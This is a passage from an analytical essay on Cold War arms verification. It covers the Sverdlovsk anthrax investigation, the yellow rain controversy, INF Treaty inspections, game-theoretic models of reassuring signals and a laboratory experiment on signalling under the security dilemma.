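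If meat was the cause, the victims should have lived wherever people bought or ate it, whereas spores carried by the wind from one point should have infected people who were in a narrow strip downwind at the same time. The researchers knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and they mapped where each had probably been during the day. Sixty had probably been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory in the north to the city limit in the south. Three of the other six had jobs that might have taken them into the strip, such as driving a truck.

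The researchers dated the release to Monday 2 April, using the cases of five army reservists and weather records from the city's airport. The reservists lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended daytime classes at a base inside the strip, beginning that Monday. Between then and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it seldom did so for the rest of the month. The same line, extended southwards, passed through six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, the farthest of them 50 kilometres away. The Soviet physicians had been right about the sick animals, but the animals had caught the disease from the same source as the people.

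Some details remained unexplained, such as why no patient was younger than 24. But tainted meat could hardly have produced this pattern by chance, and Meselson told reporters that the study was "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The study proved where the spores came from, but the researchers said they did not know what work the laboratory had been doing or what caused the release, so the study alone could not establish a breach of the convention. The evidence for a breach came from other sources, and Meselson and Perry Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, accept that the Soviet Union had a massive biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty. Early press reports of a thousand dead were far too high.

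### Haig's charge

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in West Berlin that Soviet-backed forces were waging toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He and his successor, George Shultz, gave details in two reports in 1982, which listed some 400 attacks since 1975. Most of the alleged victims were Hmong, a people from the highlands of Laos. The CIA had recruited many Hmong to fight the communists, who attacked the Hmong heavily after the Americans left. Reports of attacks also came from Cambodia and Afghanistan.

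The reports relied mainly on three kinds of evidence. Cambodian soldiers and Hmong refugees in Thailand described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people ill or killed them. Some handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. An American laboratory reported finding trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, in some of these samples and in the blood and urine of alleged victims. Haig also cited a pilot who had defected from Laos and believed he had fired poison rockets.

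Some officials knew that the laboratory evidence was weak. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a government scientist objected before Haig's speech because nobody had yet confirmed the tests, but Richard Burt of the State Department overruled her. The pilot's account also had problems. An American Air Force officer who questioned him again in January 1981 thought it very unlikely that his rockets had contained poison.

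### Pollen

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, put a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples over the following years, and all were mostly pollen.

In November 1982, American officials said that the Soviets had added the pollen on purpose to make the poison more effective, rather than treating the pollen as a reason to doubt the charge. One intelligence analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, then found a pattern that a factory in the Soviet Union would not have produced. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mix, even on a single leaf.

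Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild bees in Thailand, recognised the spots from their description as honeybee droppings. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1983) published the idea in a letter to *Science*, *Origin of Yellow Rain*. Bees digest the inside of a pollen grain and excrete the shell, and the grains in one much-discussed yellow rain sample were hollow. Nobody yet knew whether Asian honeybees defecated in groups large enough to produce a shower. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert went to Thailand and saw it happen. Wild bees flew out too high for people to see easily, and within minutes they had covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. The next month an American government team went out with the Thai expert, and its physician and interpreter were caught in a shower.

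Villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had made the same mistake in 1976, when they feared that yellow drops from the sky were poison sprayed by aircraft. Scientists from Nanjing University found pollen in the drops and attributed them to bees. They published their results in 1977, but Western investigators of yellow rain did not come across them until 1983.

A State Department official called the bee explanation "pure speculation" and pointed to other evidence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*. The explanation did not account for the reported poisons. Meselson's group had suggested that mould might have grown on the bee droppings, or that the alleged victims had eaten mouldy food. Meselson sent samples of food and droppings from Thailand to two laboratories, which found no poison in any of them. Kucewicz (1985), in the Wall Street Journal article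 *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone*, treated this result as the collapse of Meselson's theory. It weakened Meselson's suggestion about natural poisons, but the spots were still bee droppings, and by then a simpler possibility was that the original samples had never contained the reported poisons.

### Witnesses and laboratories

The early interviews were poor tests of the yellow rain charge. In 1979 an Army medical team asked its interpreters to find only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, so it did not hear from people who might have disagreed. One of the first questions on its form, "Where were you when it happened?", presupposed an attack.

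From November 1983 a joint team from the Defense and State Departments checked the stories more thoroughly, questioning witnesses again and looking for others who had been in the same place. One man had said he saw a gas attack "with his own eyes", but when the team asked how he could have seen it from the distant jungle, he said that others had told him about it. A former resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and he had seen no sign of any. Three families from neighbouring houses could not agree within four months on when an attack had happened. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not announce this, and Meselson learned of it only from declassified telegrams.

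The chemical evidence was also weak. Almost all the positive results came from one laboratory, at the University of Minnesota. It had worked with much larger amounts of the same poisons, so traces left on its equipment could have contaminated the samples. The US Army's own laboratory tested 251 samples of leaves and other material from alleged attack sites and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish government laboratories found none either. The Army and Porton Down each tested part of the sample that had given Minnesota its strongest positive result, and neither could confirm it. American military intelligence argued that the poison had broken down before the later tests, but Meselson and Perry Robinson reply that the pure compounds are stable.

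Chester Mirocha, the chemist in charge of the Minnesota tests, was not neutral. His 1982 review of his yellow rain work, quoted by Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues, opens by stating as fact that chemical or biological warfare had killed between 75,000 and 100,000 people. Someone who starts from that belief has little reason to doubt his own positive results.

The US government nevertheless kept the charge in the president's reports on Soviet violations from 1984 to 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson 1987, *Yellow Rain*), and has never withdrawn it.

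### The case for the charge today

In the fullest defence of the yellow rain allegations, *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents and interviewed 48 people with expert knowledge of the affair. They divided the evidence into 12 blocks and scored each for reliability and for how well it supported three explanations. On a scale of 0 to 10, deliberate attack averaged 7.64, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They concluded that attacks took place, but they could not identify the poison or who was responsible, and they said there was no definitive proof.

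The bee explanation is open to some fair objections. It does not cover the 69 attacks reported in Afghanistan, where mass bee flights do not seem to occur, or the quarter of reports that did not involve aircraft. It also does not explain why people fell ill and died. Meselson and Perry Robinson attribute the illnesses to disease, smoke, explosions and perhaps tear gas. That is reasonable, given that these people were living through a war, but nobody can check it case by case.

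The scores are less persuasive than they look. Several of the 12 blocks, including the attack data, the Hmong interviews and the comparison of attack reports with military activity, depend largely on the same refugees. If the refugees were mistaken, all of these blocks are wrong, and averaging them hides this dependence. Katz and Singer tested their method on Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and television crime dramas, and it gave the right answers. But for Sverdlovsk they could use the evidence that Meselson's team had collected there, and nothing comparable exists for Laos. Katz and Singer acknowledge that a researcher's bias can greatly affect the result and disclose that Katz was a consultant to the State Department. Meselson and Perry Robinson also had a position to defend.

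The two pairs of researchers also disagree about how many controls, the people tested for comparison who had not reported an attack, tested positive. Katz and Singer report trichothecenes in 26 of 146 alleged victims and in none of the controls. Meselson and Perry Robinson cite a 1987 military intelligence report that lists 24 positive results among 146 controls. If both counts are right and describe different people, 18 per cent of the alleged victims and 16 per cent of the controls tested positive, which would make a positive test almost worthless as evidence. Because the figure of 146 appears in both counts, some of the same people may have been counted as victims in one and as controls in the other. An audit of the original records might settle this.

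### Missing evidence and what each side made of it

American investigators worked mainly from Thailand because a hostile government controlled the parts of Laos where the attacks had allegedly taken place. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from this lack of access. In *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union*, a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson in 1983, Schwartzstein, who defended the charge, said that samples sometimes took a year to reach a laboratory and that the people who collected them were not scientists. He meant that nobody should expect perfect samples. Peter Ashton, a Harvard botanist, replied that these problems made the evidence inadequate.

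Nobody ever recovered a chemical shell or rocket from Laos or Cambodia. How strongly this counts against the charge depends on how likely anyone was to find one. To use invented figures, if there were 400 real attacks and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaving a weapon that somebody then handed in, the chance of finding none would be about 2 per cent, and the absence would be strong evidence against the charge. If the chance per attack was one in a thousand, the chance of finding none would be 67 per cent, and the absence would be weak evidence. Someone convinced of Soviet guilt will tend to assume the lower figure. The higher one seems closer here, because refugees brought out many samples of yellow spots, and CIA officers questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers without hearing of any such weapon.

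The two sides also disagree about which years of testimony to trust. Katz and Singer prefer the reports from before 1983, because they think refugees later learned that claiming to be victims had advantages. Meselson and Perry Robinson prefer the later interviews, because investigators had only then started to check what witnesses told them. American military intelligence argued that the attacks had mostly stopped by 1983. That would explain why the new team found nothing recent, but not why earlier witnesses changed their stories.

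The Soviet Union chose to deny access to Sverdlovsk, and Reagan officials counted such refusals against it. A secret paper now in the Reagan Library cites "many instances" in which the Soviet Union had refused to help with verification when on-site inspection might have resolved a doubt. But refusal is weak evidence against a government that refuses nearly everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a guilty Soviet government would refuse 95 per cent of the time and an innocent but secretive one 80 per cent. By the rule used earlier for alarms, a refusal should raise a suspicion of 30 per cent only to about 34 per cent. Soviet denials were no more informative, since Moscow flatly denied both charges, and one denial was false while the other was probably true.

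Beliefs about one accusation also influenced beliefs about the other. An official who was sure about Sverdlovsk had some reason to find yellow rain more likely, since a state that secretly makes biological weapons is more likely to use them or give them to allies. The Federation of American Scientists made the opposite inference and rejected both accusations. Each side was therefore wrong about one of them, and might have avoided the error by judging them separately.

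Meselson's record is the best argument for investigating such accusations on site. He can be criticized for finding the false Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible and credited with exposing the false American account of yellow rain. In both cases he kept asking to see the place and the people, and he changed his mind about Sverdlovsk once he could see them.

### What access would have had to provide

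Sverdlovsk counts against relying on trust. The convention gave other governments almost no chance of detecting a hidden programme, and they had a lead only because an accident killed people in a large city. Establishing where the spores had come from then took 15 years, far too long to meet even the "adequate" standard. A government that feared its rival was an opportunist had good reason to find the treaty's verification insufficient.

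Yellow rain shows the danger of accusing a state on weak evidence. A false alarm is hard to correct, because an accused state that has refused inspections elsewhere cannot easily prove its innocence. Even a government that expects the worst of its rival should therefore want inspection rights, if only to avoid making charges it cannot support. A government that thinks its rival is merely frightened has a further reason to want them, because they can protect the rival from false accusations.

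The decisive evidence at Sverdlovsk was outside the suspected facility, in family interviews, gravestones and weather records, and researchers could collect it only after the Soviet state had collapsed. A right to enter suspicious buildings would not have been enough, because inspectors might have seen a vaccine laboratory and left. In Southeast Asia, investigators needed early interviews with cross-checks, properly chosen controls, and several laboratories testing parts of each sample without knowing where it came from. Katz and Singer report that the samples no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the tests.

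## Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection, 1986–1991

For forty years Soviet governments treated foreign inspectors as spies, and the nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s relied only on national technical means (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Between 1986 and 1988 Moscow admitted inspectors to its military exercises and then to its missile bases. For some months in 1987 it pressed for more access than Washington was willing to give. American officials disagreed about what this meant. Soviet consent might be weak evidence of good intentions, just as the Soviet refusal over Sverdlovsk had been weak evidence of guilt.

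### Stockholm and the INF Treaty

The first agreement was the Stockholm Document of September 1986, which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed. It dealt with the fear of surprise attack in Europe. Because a large exercise can hide preparations for an invasion, a state had to announce any exercise with more than 17,000 troops 42 days ahead and invite the others to observe. States could also send four officers on a challenge inspection, which the host could not refuse. Moscow had now accepted the principle of mandatory inspection, whereas in 1962 Kuznetsov had offered only "invitational" visits. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, a New Agency*, a chapter from a history of the American inspectors, counts only five inspections in 1987, one of them by the United States.

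The second agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Until early 1987 Gorbachev would not sign such a treaty without limits on long-range weapons and missile defences as well. On 25 February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to drop this condition, and the Politburo agreed the next day. In his memorandum, which the National Security Archive (2019) summarises, Yakovlev based his case mainly on American politics. He argued that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Such an initiative would also offset the bad publicity from new Soviet nuclear tests. Yakovlev thought the necessary concessions would not affect Soviet security.

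In March the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviets surprised it by accepting. In April Gorbachev offered Shultz a verification regime that went further than Washington would accept. He also gave up the SS-23, a new mobile missile. By the Soviet account its range was only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty, and many Soviet officers criticised the decision to destroy all 239 of them. In total the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

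### Five kinds of inspection

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and inspections began on 1 July 1988. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States 31. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections* describes five types of inspection, and the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the number of inspections of each type up to June 1994.

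| Type | What it allowed | American inspections | Soviet or Russian inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checking the declared missiles and sites in the first 60 days | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watching the destruction of missiles, launchers and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | Confirming that a site had stopped all work on the banned missiles | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Checking any declared site, active or closed, within a yearly quota | 105 | 105 |
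| Continuous monitoring | Keeping up to 30 resident inspectors at the gates of one plant | 290 | 279 |

The monitoring figures presumably count teams arriving in rotation, since each side watched a single plant.

The short-notice quota was 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. That allowed 105 inspections in the first six years, so both sides used them all. They did not have to save visits for a suspicious signal later in the year, as Dean had expected to do under a test ban quota of three.

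The Americans stationed their resident inspectors at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, that had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile banned by the treaty. The factory still produced the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, said in remarks published by the National Academies Press that the Americans wanted to be sure only SS-25s were leaving. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant at Magna, Utah.

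The treaty did not give either side the right to search undeclared places. Inspectors would probably detect a missile that returned to a closed base, but they had no chance of finding one that had always been somewhere else. That task was left to satellites and other intelligence. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director acknowledged that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had hidden no missiles. He said that only "anytime, anywhere inspections without a possibility of refusal" offered any hope of that, and that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States was not in American interests.

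### Why Washington withdrew its own demand

The United States had itself asked for something close to that right in March 1987. According to Time, some hard-liners saw the demand as a way to make the Soviets reject a treaty. *The Glasnost Watch and more*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described one plan under discussion that would have allowed inspections at two hours' notice and placed six teams of 100 inspectors in the other country.

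Once Moscow seemed likely to accept inspections, American agencies had to consider what Soviet inspectors would see. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to bar challenge inspections from places with sensitive intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet inspectors near their own sensitive bases. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported these objections in August 1987, when the administration gave up its broader inspection demand. "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be," Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told Time.

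The administration gave a different reason, which was that a complete ban would be easier to police. In July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, whereas the earlier plan would have left each side with 100 warheads. A State Department spokeswoman argued that there would be far fewer opportunities for illegal activity once the factories and bases were gone (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*). This argument is sound, because under a complete ban one missile seen anywhere is a violation, and a hidden force cannot openly train or test. But it does not explain why the agencies wanted to close particular sites to inspectors, since the Soviets would have learned the same secrets there under either plan.

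The risk of espionage led the United States to refuse an inspection regime it had itself proposed, even though it was not hiding banned missiles. Khrushchev had cited the same risk in the test ban talks. The retreat showed that Washington required a lower probability of detection than its public demand implied. Officials who held the deterrence model had conflicting aims. In the same month, Dewey argued that past Soviet violations made strict verification perhaps the most critical part of any new treaty, but the strictest verification would also have given a distrusted rival the most access to American secrets.

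### When consent to inspection means something

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) shows that a trustworthy state can use a costly signal to prove that it is trustworthy if such states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. The signal separates the two types when only trustworthy states would take the risk. Kydd applies this theory of reassurance to Gorbachev.

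Some invented numbers show how this applies to inspection. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to any state and that letting inspectors in costs any state 4 in lost secrets. A cheat loses 9 more if the inspectors expose it. A security seeker gains 10 − 4 = 6 by accepting inspection. If *p* is the detection probability, a cheat gains 6 − 9*p* on average. It declines only if

4 + 9*p* > 10,

which means that *p* must exceed two thirds.

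If *p*, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, is 0.3, the cheat still gains 3.3 by accepting inspection, so both kinds of state accept. A government that saw a 60 per cent chance that its rival was a cheat should therefore not change that estimate when the rival consents, and a clean report would lower it only to about 51 per cent. If *p* is 0.7, the cheat would lose 0.3 by accepting. Only the security seeker then agrees, so its consent identifies it before the first visit.

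The result also depends on how much harm the loss of secrets does. If that harm is 8 instead of 4, the cheat declines once *p* exceeds about 0.22, while the security seeker still gains 2. If it is above 10, neither accepts. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) says in a note that an aggressor can easily copy a concession with little military importance, so a persuasive signal needs "some middling value of risk". Consent from a very secretive government can therefore be better evidence than the same consent from an open one. But the observer has to know how much the government minds losing secrets, and the Soviet government was starting to mind less under Gorbachev's policy of openness.

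By this reasoning, Soviet consent to the final INF rules was weak evidence that there was no hidden missile force. A government hiding missiles away from declared sites would have had little to fear from inspectors. The March proposal would have been a more demanding test. Moscow accepted it in principle, but Washington withdrew it before the Soviets had to carry it out. A sceptic could also argue that Soviet leaders had guessed that Washington would back down and so risked nothing by accepting.

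The destruction of the missiles was better evidence of Soviet intent than the inspections were. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including the SS-23s. But the treaty also removed American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets very quickly, and the National Security Archive attributes the Soviet military's support for the treaty to its fear of them. An opportunist might therefore have accepted the same bargain.

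*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) credits Kydd's later book with showing that rational states can use costly gestures to reduce even very high distrust to a manageable level. Acharya and Ramsay's own model gives a more pessimistic result. In it, two states that seek only security are slightly unsure whether military technology favours the attacker. Each may be certain that it favours the defender, and certain that the other state knows this, but unsure whether the other knows that it knows, and so on. If holding back is risky enough, even this remote doubt makes both sides arm, and talking beforehand often does not help. The doubt is about the military situation, not motives. Gorbachev could address it by changing the forces that made an attack look possible, as well as by showing goodwill.

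### Who changed their minds, and on what evidence

Reagan was still cautious after the Soviets accepted the March proposal. In a speech on 10 April 1987, he said the one word for relations with Moscow was "proceeding". In May 1988, a reporter in Moscow asked him whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, as he had called it in 1983. Reagan said he had been talking about another time. Shultz, who negotiated with Gorbachev repeatedly in those years, changed his view in the same way. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification had become a symbol of growing trust.

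Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, remained sceptical of Soviet intentions. In September 1987 he wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and Reagan overruled him. But Reagan backed his refusal to change the American positions on long-range weapons and missile defence, so Reagan's growing trust in Gorbachev had limits. Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, also remained sceptical. In a November 1987 memorandum he argued that Soviet leaders wanted to modernise their economy largely to increase Soviet power, and that they needed a calm period abroad to do it.

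The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how such judgements came about. Her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses archival records to compare the Reagan case with the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union and British assessments of Nazi Germany. She found that political leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meetings, and interpreted it according to their existing beliefs. They sometimes overlooked signals that theorists would call costly. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the rival's weapons and forces, which they had the staff and methods to count. Reagan and Shultz could therefore revise their view after meeting Gorbachev, while analysts who saw Soviet forces still modernising had less reason to do so.

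Her findings are a problem for Kydd's theory as a description of what happened, though not as advice. If Reagan changed his mind mainly because of conversations, he was relying on evidence that a skilled opportunist could fake. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. The agencies' method had the opposite weakness. Armies take years to shrink, so numbers of tanks and missiles are slow to reflect a change of aims.

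Jervis distinguished signals, which mean something because both sides understand them, from indices, which observers trust because they seem inseparable from a state's real character or strength. Don Casler and Yarhi-Milo explain this distinction in a tribute to him that appeared with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Reagan seems to have treated Gorbachev's manner in private as an index, while the CIA's analysts preferred the size of the Soviet army; each chose the evidence that was easiest to collect in their job.

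George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989 and ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union the following month. The review held up relations for several months, and Baker later described the result as "mush". By then American inspectors had completed the baseline inspections and had been watching Soviet missiles destroyed since the previous summer. The inspections could not resolve the doubts of Bush's advisers about whether Gorbachev would stay in power and whether he wanted peace or only a pause. In May Bush said in a speech that he wanted to move "beyond containment", but that Soviet promises were not enough. He asked for smaller Soviet forces and freedom for Eastern Europe, and revived Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal. After communist governments in Eastern Europe fell that autumn without Soviet intervention, his administration became much less doubtful.

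### Weakness, reform and troop cuts

Economic weakness is the main alternative to the view that Gorbachev accepted inspection to reassure the West. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and military spending was very heavy. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that this decline pushed Moscow into retreat, and it probably did make Soviet leaders more eager for agreements. But earlier leaders had kept refusing inspection during the same slowdown, so weakness alone does not explain why the change came in 1986. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his February 1987 memorandum, Yakovlev also cited the political timetable in Washington and the reputation of Soviet reform in Europe.

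Weakness also affects how much an observer should infer from Soviet consent. If a state badly needs to cut its military spending, so that being trusted is worth 16 in the illustration instead of 10, a cheat accepts inspection even when exposure is certain, because it still gains 3 (16 − 4 − 9). Kydd's 1997 model implies that weak states, and states for which an arms race is very costly, are especially likely to signal good intentions by refraining from building weapons, which supports a benign reading of Soviet restraint. But a weak opportunist might have done the same, and Gates in effect thought that it would.

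Domestic reform explains the timing better. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, needed calmer foreign relations to change the Soviet system, and depended less on secrecy than his predecessors had. The reforms were also better evidence of his intentions than the inspections were. An opportunist seeking a pause could have admitted 30 foreigners to the gates of a missile factory at little risk. Allowing contested elections, as Gorbachev did in March 1989, was far more dangerous because it weakened the party's control at home.

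In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. He would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. This was costly in Kydd's sense, because tanks in Eastern Europe were useful for attacking the West and for controlling Soviet allies. The announcement came too late to explain why Reagan had changed his mind by May. It also did not convince Bush, who ordered his review two months later, before the Soviet Union had carried out most of the cuts.

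These explanations are compatible. A government that needed money and wanted to reform had good reasons to reassure its rivals. The inspections may have mattered less as proof of Soviet intentions than as protection for American leaders who wanted to act on a more favourable view of those intentions. Reagan could tell a sceptical Senate that inspectors would be at the missile bases even if he was wrong about Gorbachev.

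### The hidden biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union continued to run the world's largest biological weapons programme while American officers were counting missiles. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British leaders raised the matter privately with Moscow in 1990. In January 1991 experts from the two countries visited four Soviet sites and found signs of offensive work, which their hosts denied. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

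INF inspectors could visit only missile sites, so they could not have found the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. A state with such a programme could accept the INF rules at almost no extra risk of exposure. Anyone who concluded in 1988 that the Soviet government must be keeping its other agreements because it was willing to open its missile bases was mistaken.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is more ambiguous evidence of Soviet aims. Under the deterrence model it strongly suggests opportunism, since Moscow kept violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which had almost no means of detecting violations, while complying with the INF Treaty, which provided for inspectors. A defender of the spiral model could reply that Soviet scientists and officers believed the Americans also had a secret programme, and that Gorbachev may have had little control over the Soviet one. He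 knew something of it by 1990, when a Politburo member sent him a memorandum about it. Fear or weak control might explain why the programme continued, but it would have been dangerous in either case.

Washington and London mostly kept quiet about their discovery that the Soviet government was violating another treaty, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. They continued to treat him as a partner in nuclear arms control. In July 1991 Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with still more detailed inspection rules. It is hard to describe a rival that cooperates on one treaty while violating another with a single probability that it is an opportunist. A government may need a separate estimate for each kind of weapon, since the gain from cheating and the chance of exposure can differ greatly between them.

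### Jervis's later view of the Cold War

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) concluded from newly opened archives that the Cold War was not mainly caused by a security dilemma, in which two frightened states want only to keep what they have. If it had been a pure security dilemma, earlier and better inspection might have ended it. Jervis wrote that the root of the conflict was at best "a clash of social systems". Soviet leaders did not plan to conquer Western Europe, but they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so they did not want to preserve the existing order. The United States would gladly have frozen that order but thought this impossible, so it often tried to reduce Soviet influence.

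Jervis calls one version of such a conflict a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides might give up expansion in return for safety, but something other than mistrust, such as technology or the nature of their political systems, prevents them from being safe. In that case they have not missed a chance for lasting friendship, and neither inspectors nor reassuring gestures can create one.

Jervis finds the ordinary security dilemma in parts of the Cold War, chiefly in the arms competition after the mid-1960s, when both governments feared falling behind more than they hoped to gain from being ahead. In Europe, the Soviet Union kept a large army organized for attack, though Jervis sees no reason to think its leaders seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950. Western governments had to assume the worst and responded with nuclear forces that threatened the Soviet Union in turn. Jervis thinks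 a defensive Soviet posture would have reassured the West, and that Gorbachev understood this. The Stockholm and INF inspections dealt with this part of the conflict, where reassurance had a real chance of working.

Gavin, a historian, recalls that the article stunned him and that he asked Jervis what could count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not. Jervis did not concede and replied with questions of his own. His argument also faces an objection from historians who blame American ambitions. They point out that Washington answered Gorbachev's concessions by demanding more, and Gorbachev complained to Shultz in October 1987 that the Americans were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". Jervis accepts that even complete archives might not reveal how either side would have responded to a different policy. But he thinks the Cold War could end only after the Soviet Union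 had changed fundamentally, and he includes in that change Gorbachev's decision to stop treating world politics as a class struggle.

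## Experiments on whether reassuring signals change beliefs

George Shultz and Robert Gates drew different conclusions from the same Soviet concessions in 1987. It is hard to tell why from the archives, because the two men also had different earlier opinions and different evidence. An experimenter can separate these causes by giving people the same starting odds that a rival is hostile and then showing them the same friendly act. Political scientists have run such experiments on students, members of the public and occasionally politicians.

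### A security dilemma played for a dollar

Kydd's theory of reassurance implies that security seekers can always find a gesture that identifies them as such, however little the other side trusts them. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the theory on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each of 18 sessions, participants played a two-round game between 24 and 43 times, with a new random partner each time.

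Some players had the payoffs of a security seeker and others those of an opportunist. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In each round, both players simultaneously chose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in the second round were as follows.

| Outcome | Security seeker receives | Opportunist receives |
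|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | $0 | $0 |

The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by a stake that varied from 0.2 to 2. Between rounds, players learned what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type, and said how confident they were. A correct guess earned 50 cents.

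With these payoffs, a friendly first move costs an opportunist 33 cents times the stake, whatever the partner does. It could fool a security seeker into cooperating in the second round, which would earn the opportunist an extra 67 cents. If the chance of meeting a security seeker is one in three, the expected gain is about 22 cents, so imitating a security seeker pays only when the stake is below about 0.67.

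Security seekers risk less, because they gain 33 cents times the stake if the partner also cooperates and lose the same amount if the partner defects. If only security seekers cooperate, their average loss at the same odds is about 11 cents times the stake. They also gain the same 22 cents from later cooperation, so they should take the risk at any stake below 2. At stakes between 0.67 and 2, only security seekers should cooperate, so a friendly first move should prove that the player is a security seeker.

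The range of useful stakes shrinks quickly as trust falls. With the same payoffs but only a one-in-ten chance of meeting a security seeker, the range would run from 0.20 to 0.25. As Kydd says, a suitable first step still exists, but two very mistrustful governments would have to get its size almost exactly right without knowing each other's payoffs.

### What the players did

The players responded to the stakes in the direction the theory predicts. Opportunists cooperated much less often once the stake rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while security seekers kept cooperating at about the same rate up to 0.6 and became more cautious only above that. Security seekers therefore made fewer than 60 per cent of the friendly first moves at the lowest stake and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. A friendly move raised the partner's trust more when it had been riskier to make, and it made the partner more willing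 to cooperate in the second round. Pairs of security seekers did best at intermediate stakes, where friendly moves were both fairly common and fairly convincing.

However, participants cooperated far less than the model predicts. Under the model, two security seekers should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stake. With all levels of trust combined, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent, at a stake of 0.6. With high trust, it reached 54 per cent at best. With low trust, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, after trials with low trust alone had gone badly.

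Because students can't be expected to play a game perfectly, Yoder and Haynes also calculated a security seeker's best first move given how the other students actually behaved. Where cooperation was the better first move, security seekers still defected 43.4 per cent of the time. With high trust and a stake of 0.6, cooperating first was worth 91 cents on average, while defecting first was worth 65. Play hardly changed as students gained practice over the course of a session.

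Some of these players may have disliked risk, but they also drew weaker conclusions from what they saw. Among security seekers who should have cooperated first, seeing a partner cooperate raised trust by an average of 0.254 for those who had cooperated and 0.189 for those who had defected. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. The guesses are probably better evidence than the trust ratings, because players earned money for correct guesses and nothing suggests that they earned any for stating their confidence accurately.

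Yoder and Haynes relate this to offensive realism, a theory in which states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. They think the theory is wrong about rational states, because a rational state cannot ignore an informative signal. But it may describe how some people think. If so, whether a reassuring gesture works depends partly on who is in office in the state that receives it.

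### Three reasons why two observers may still disagree

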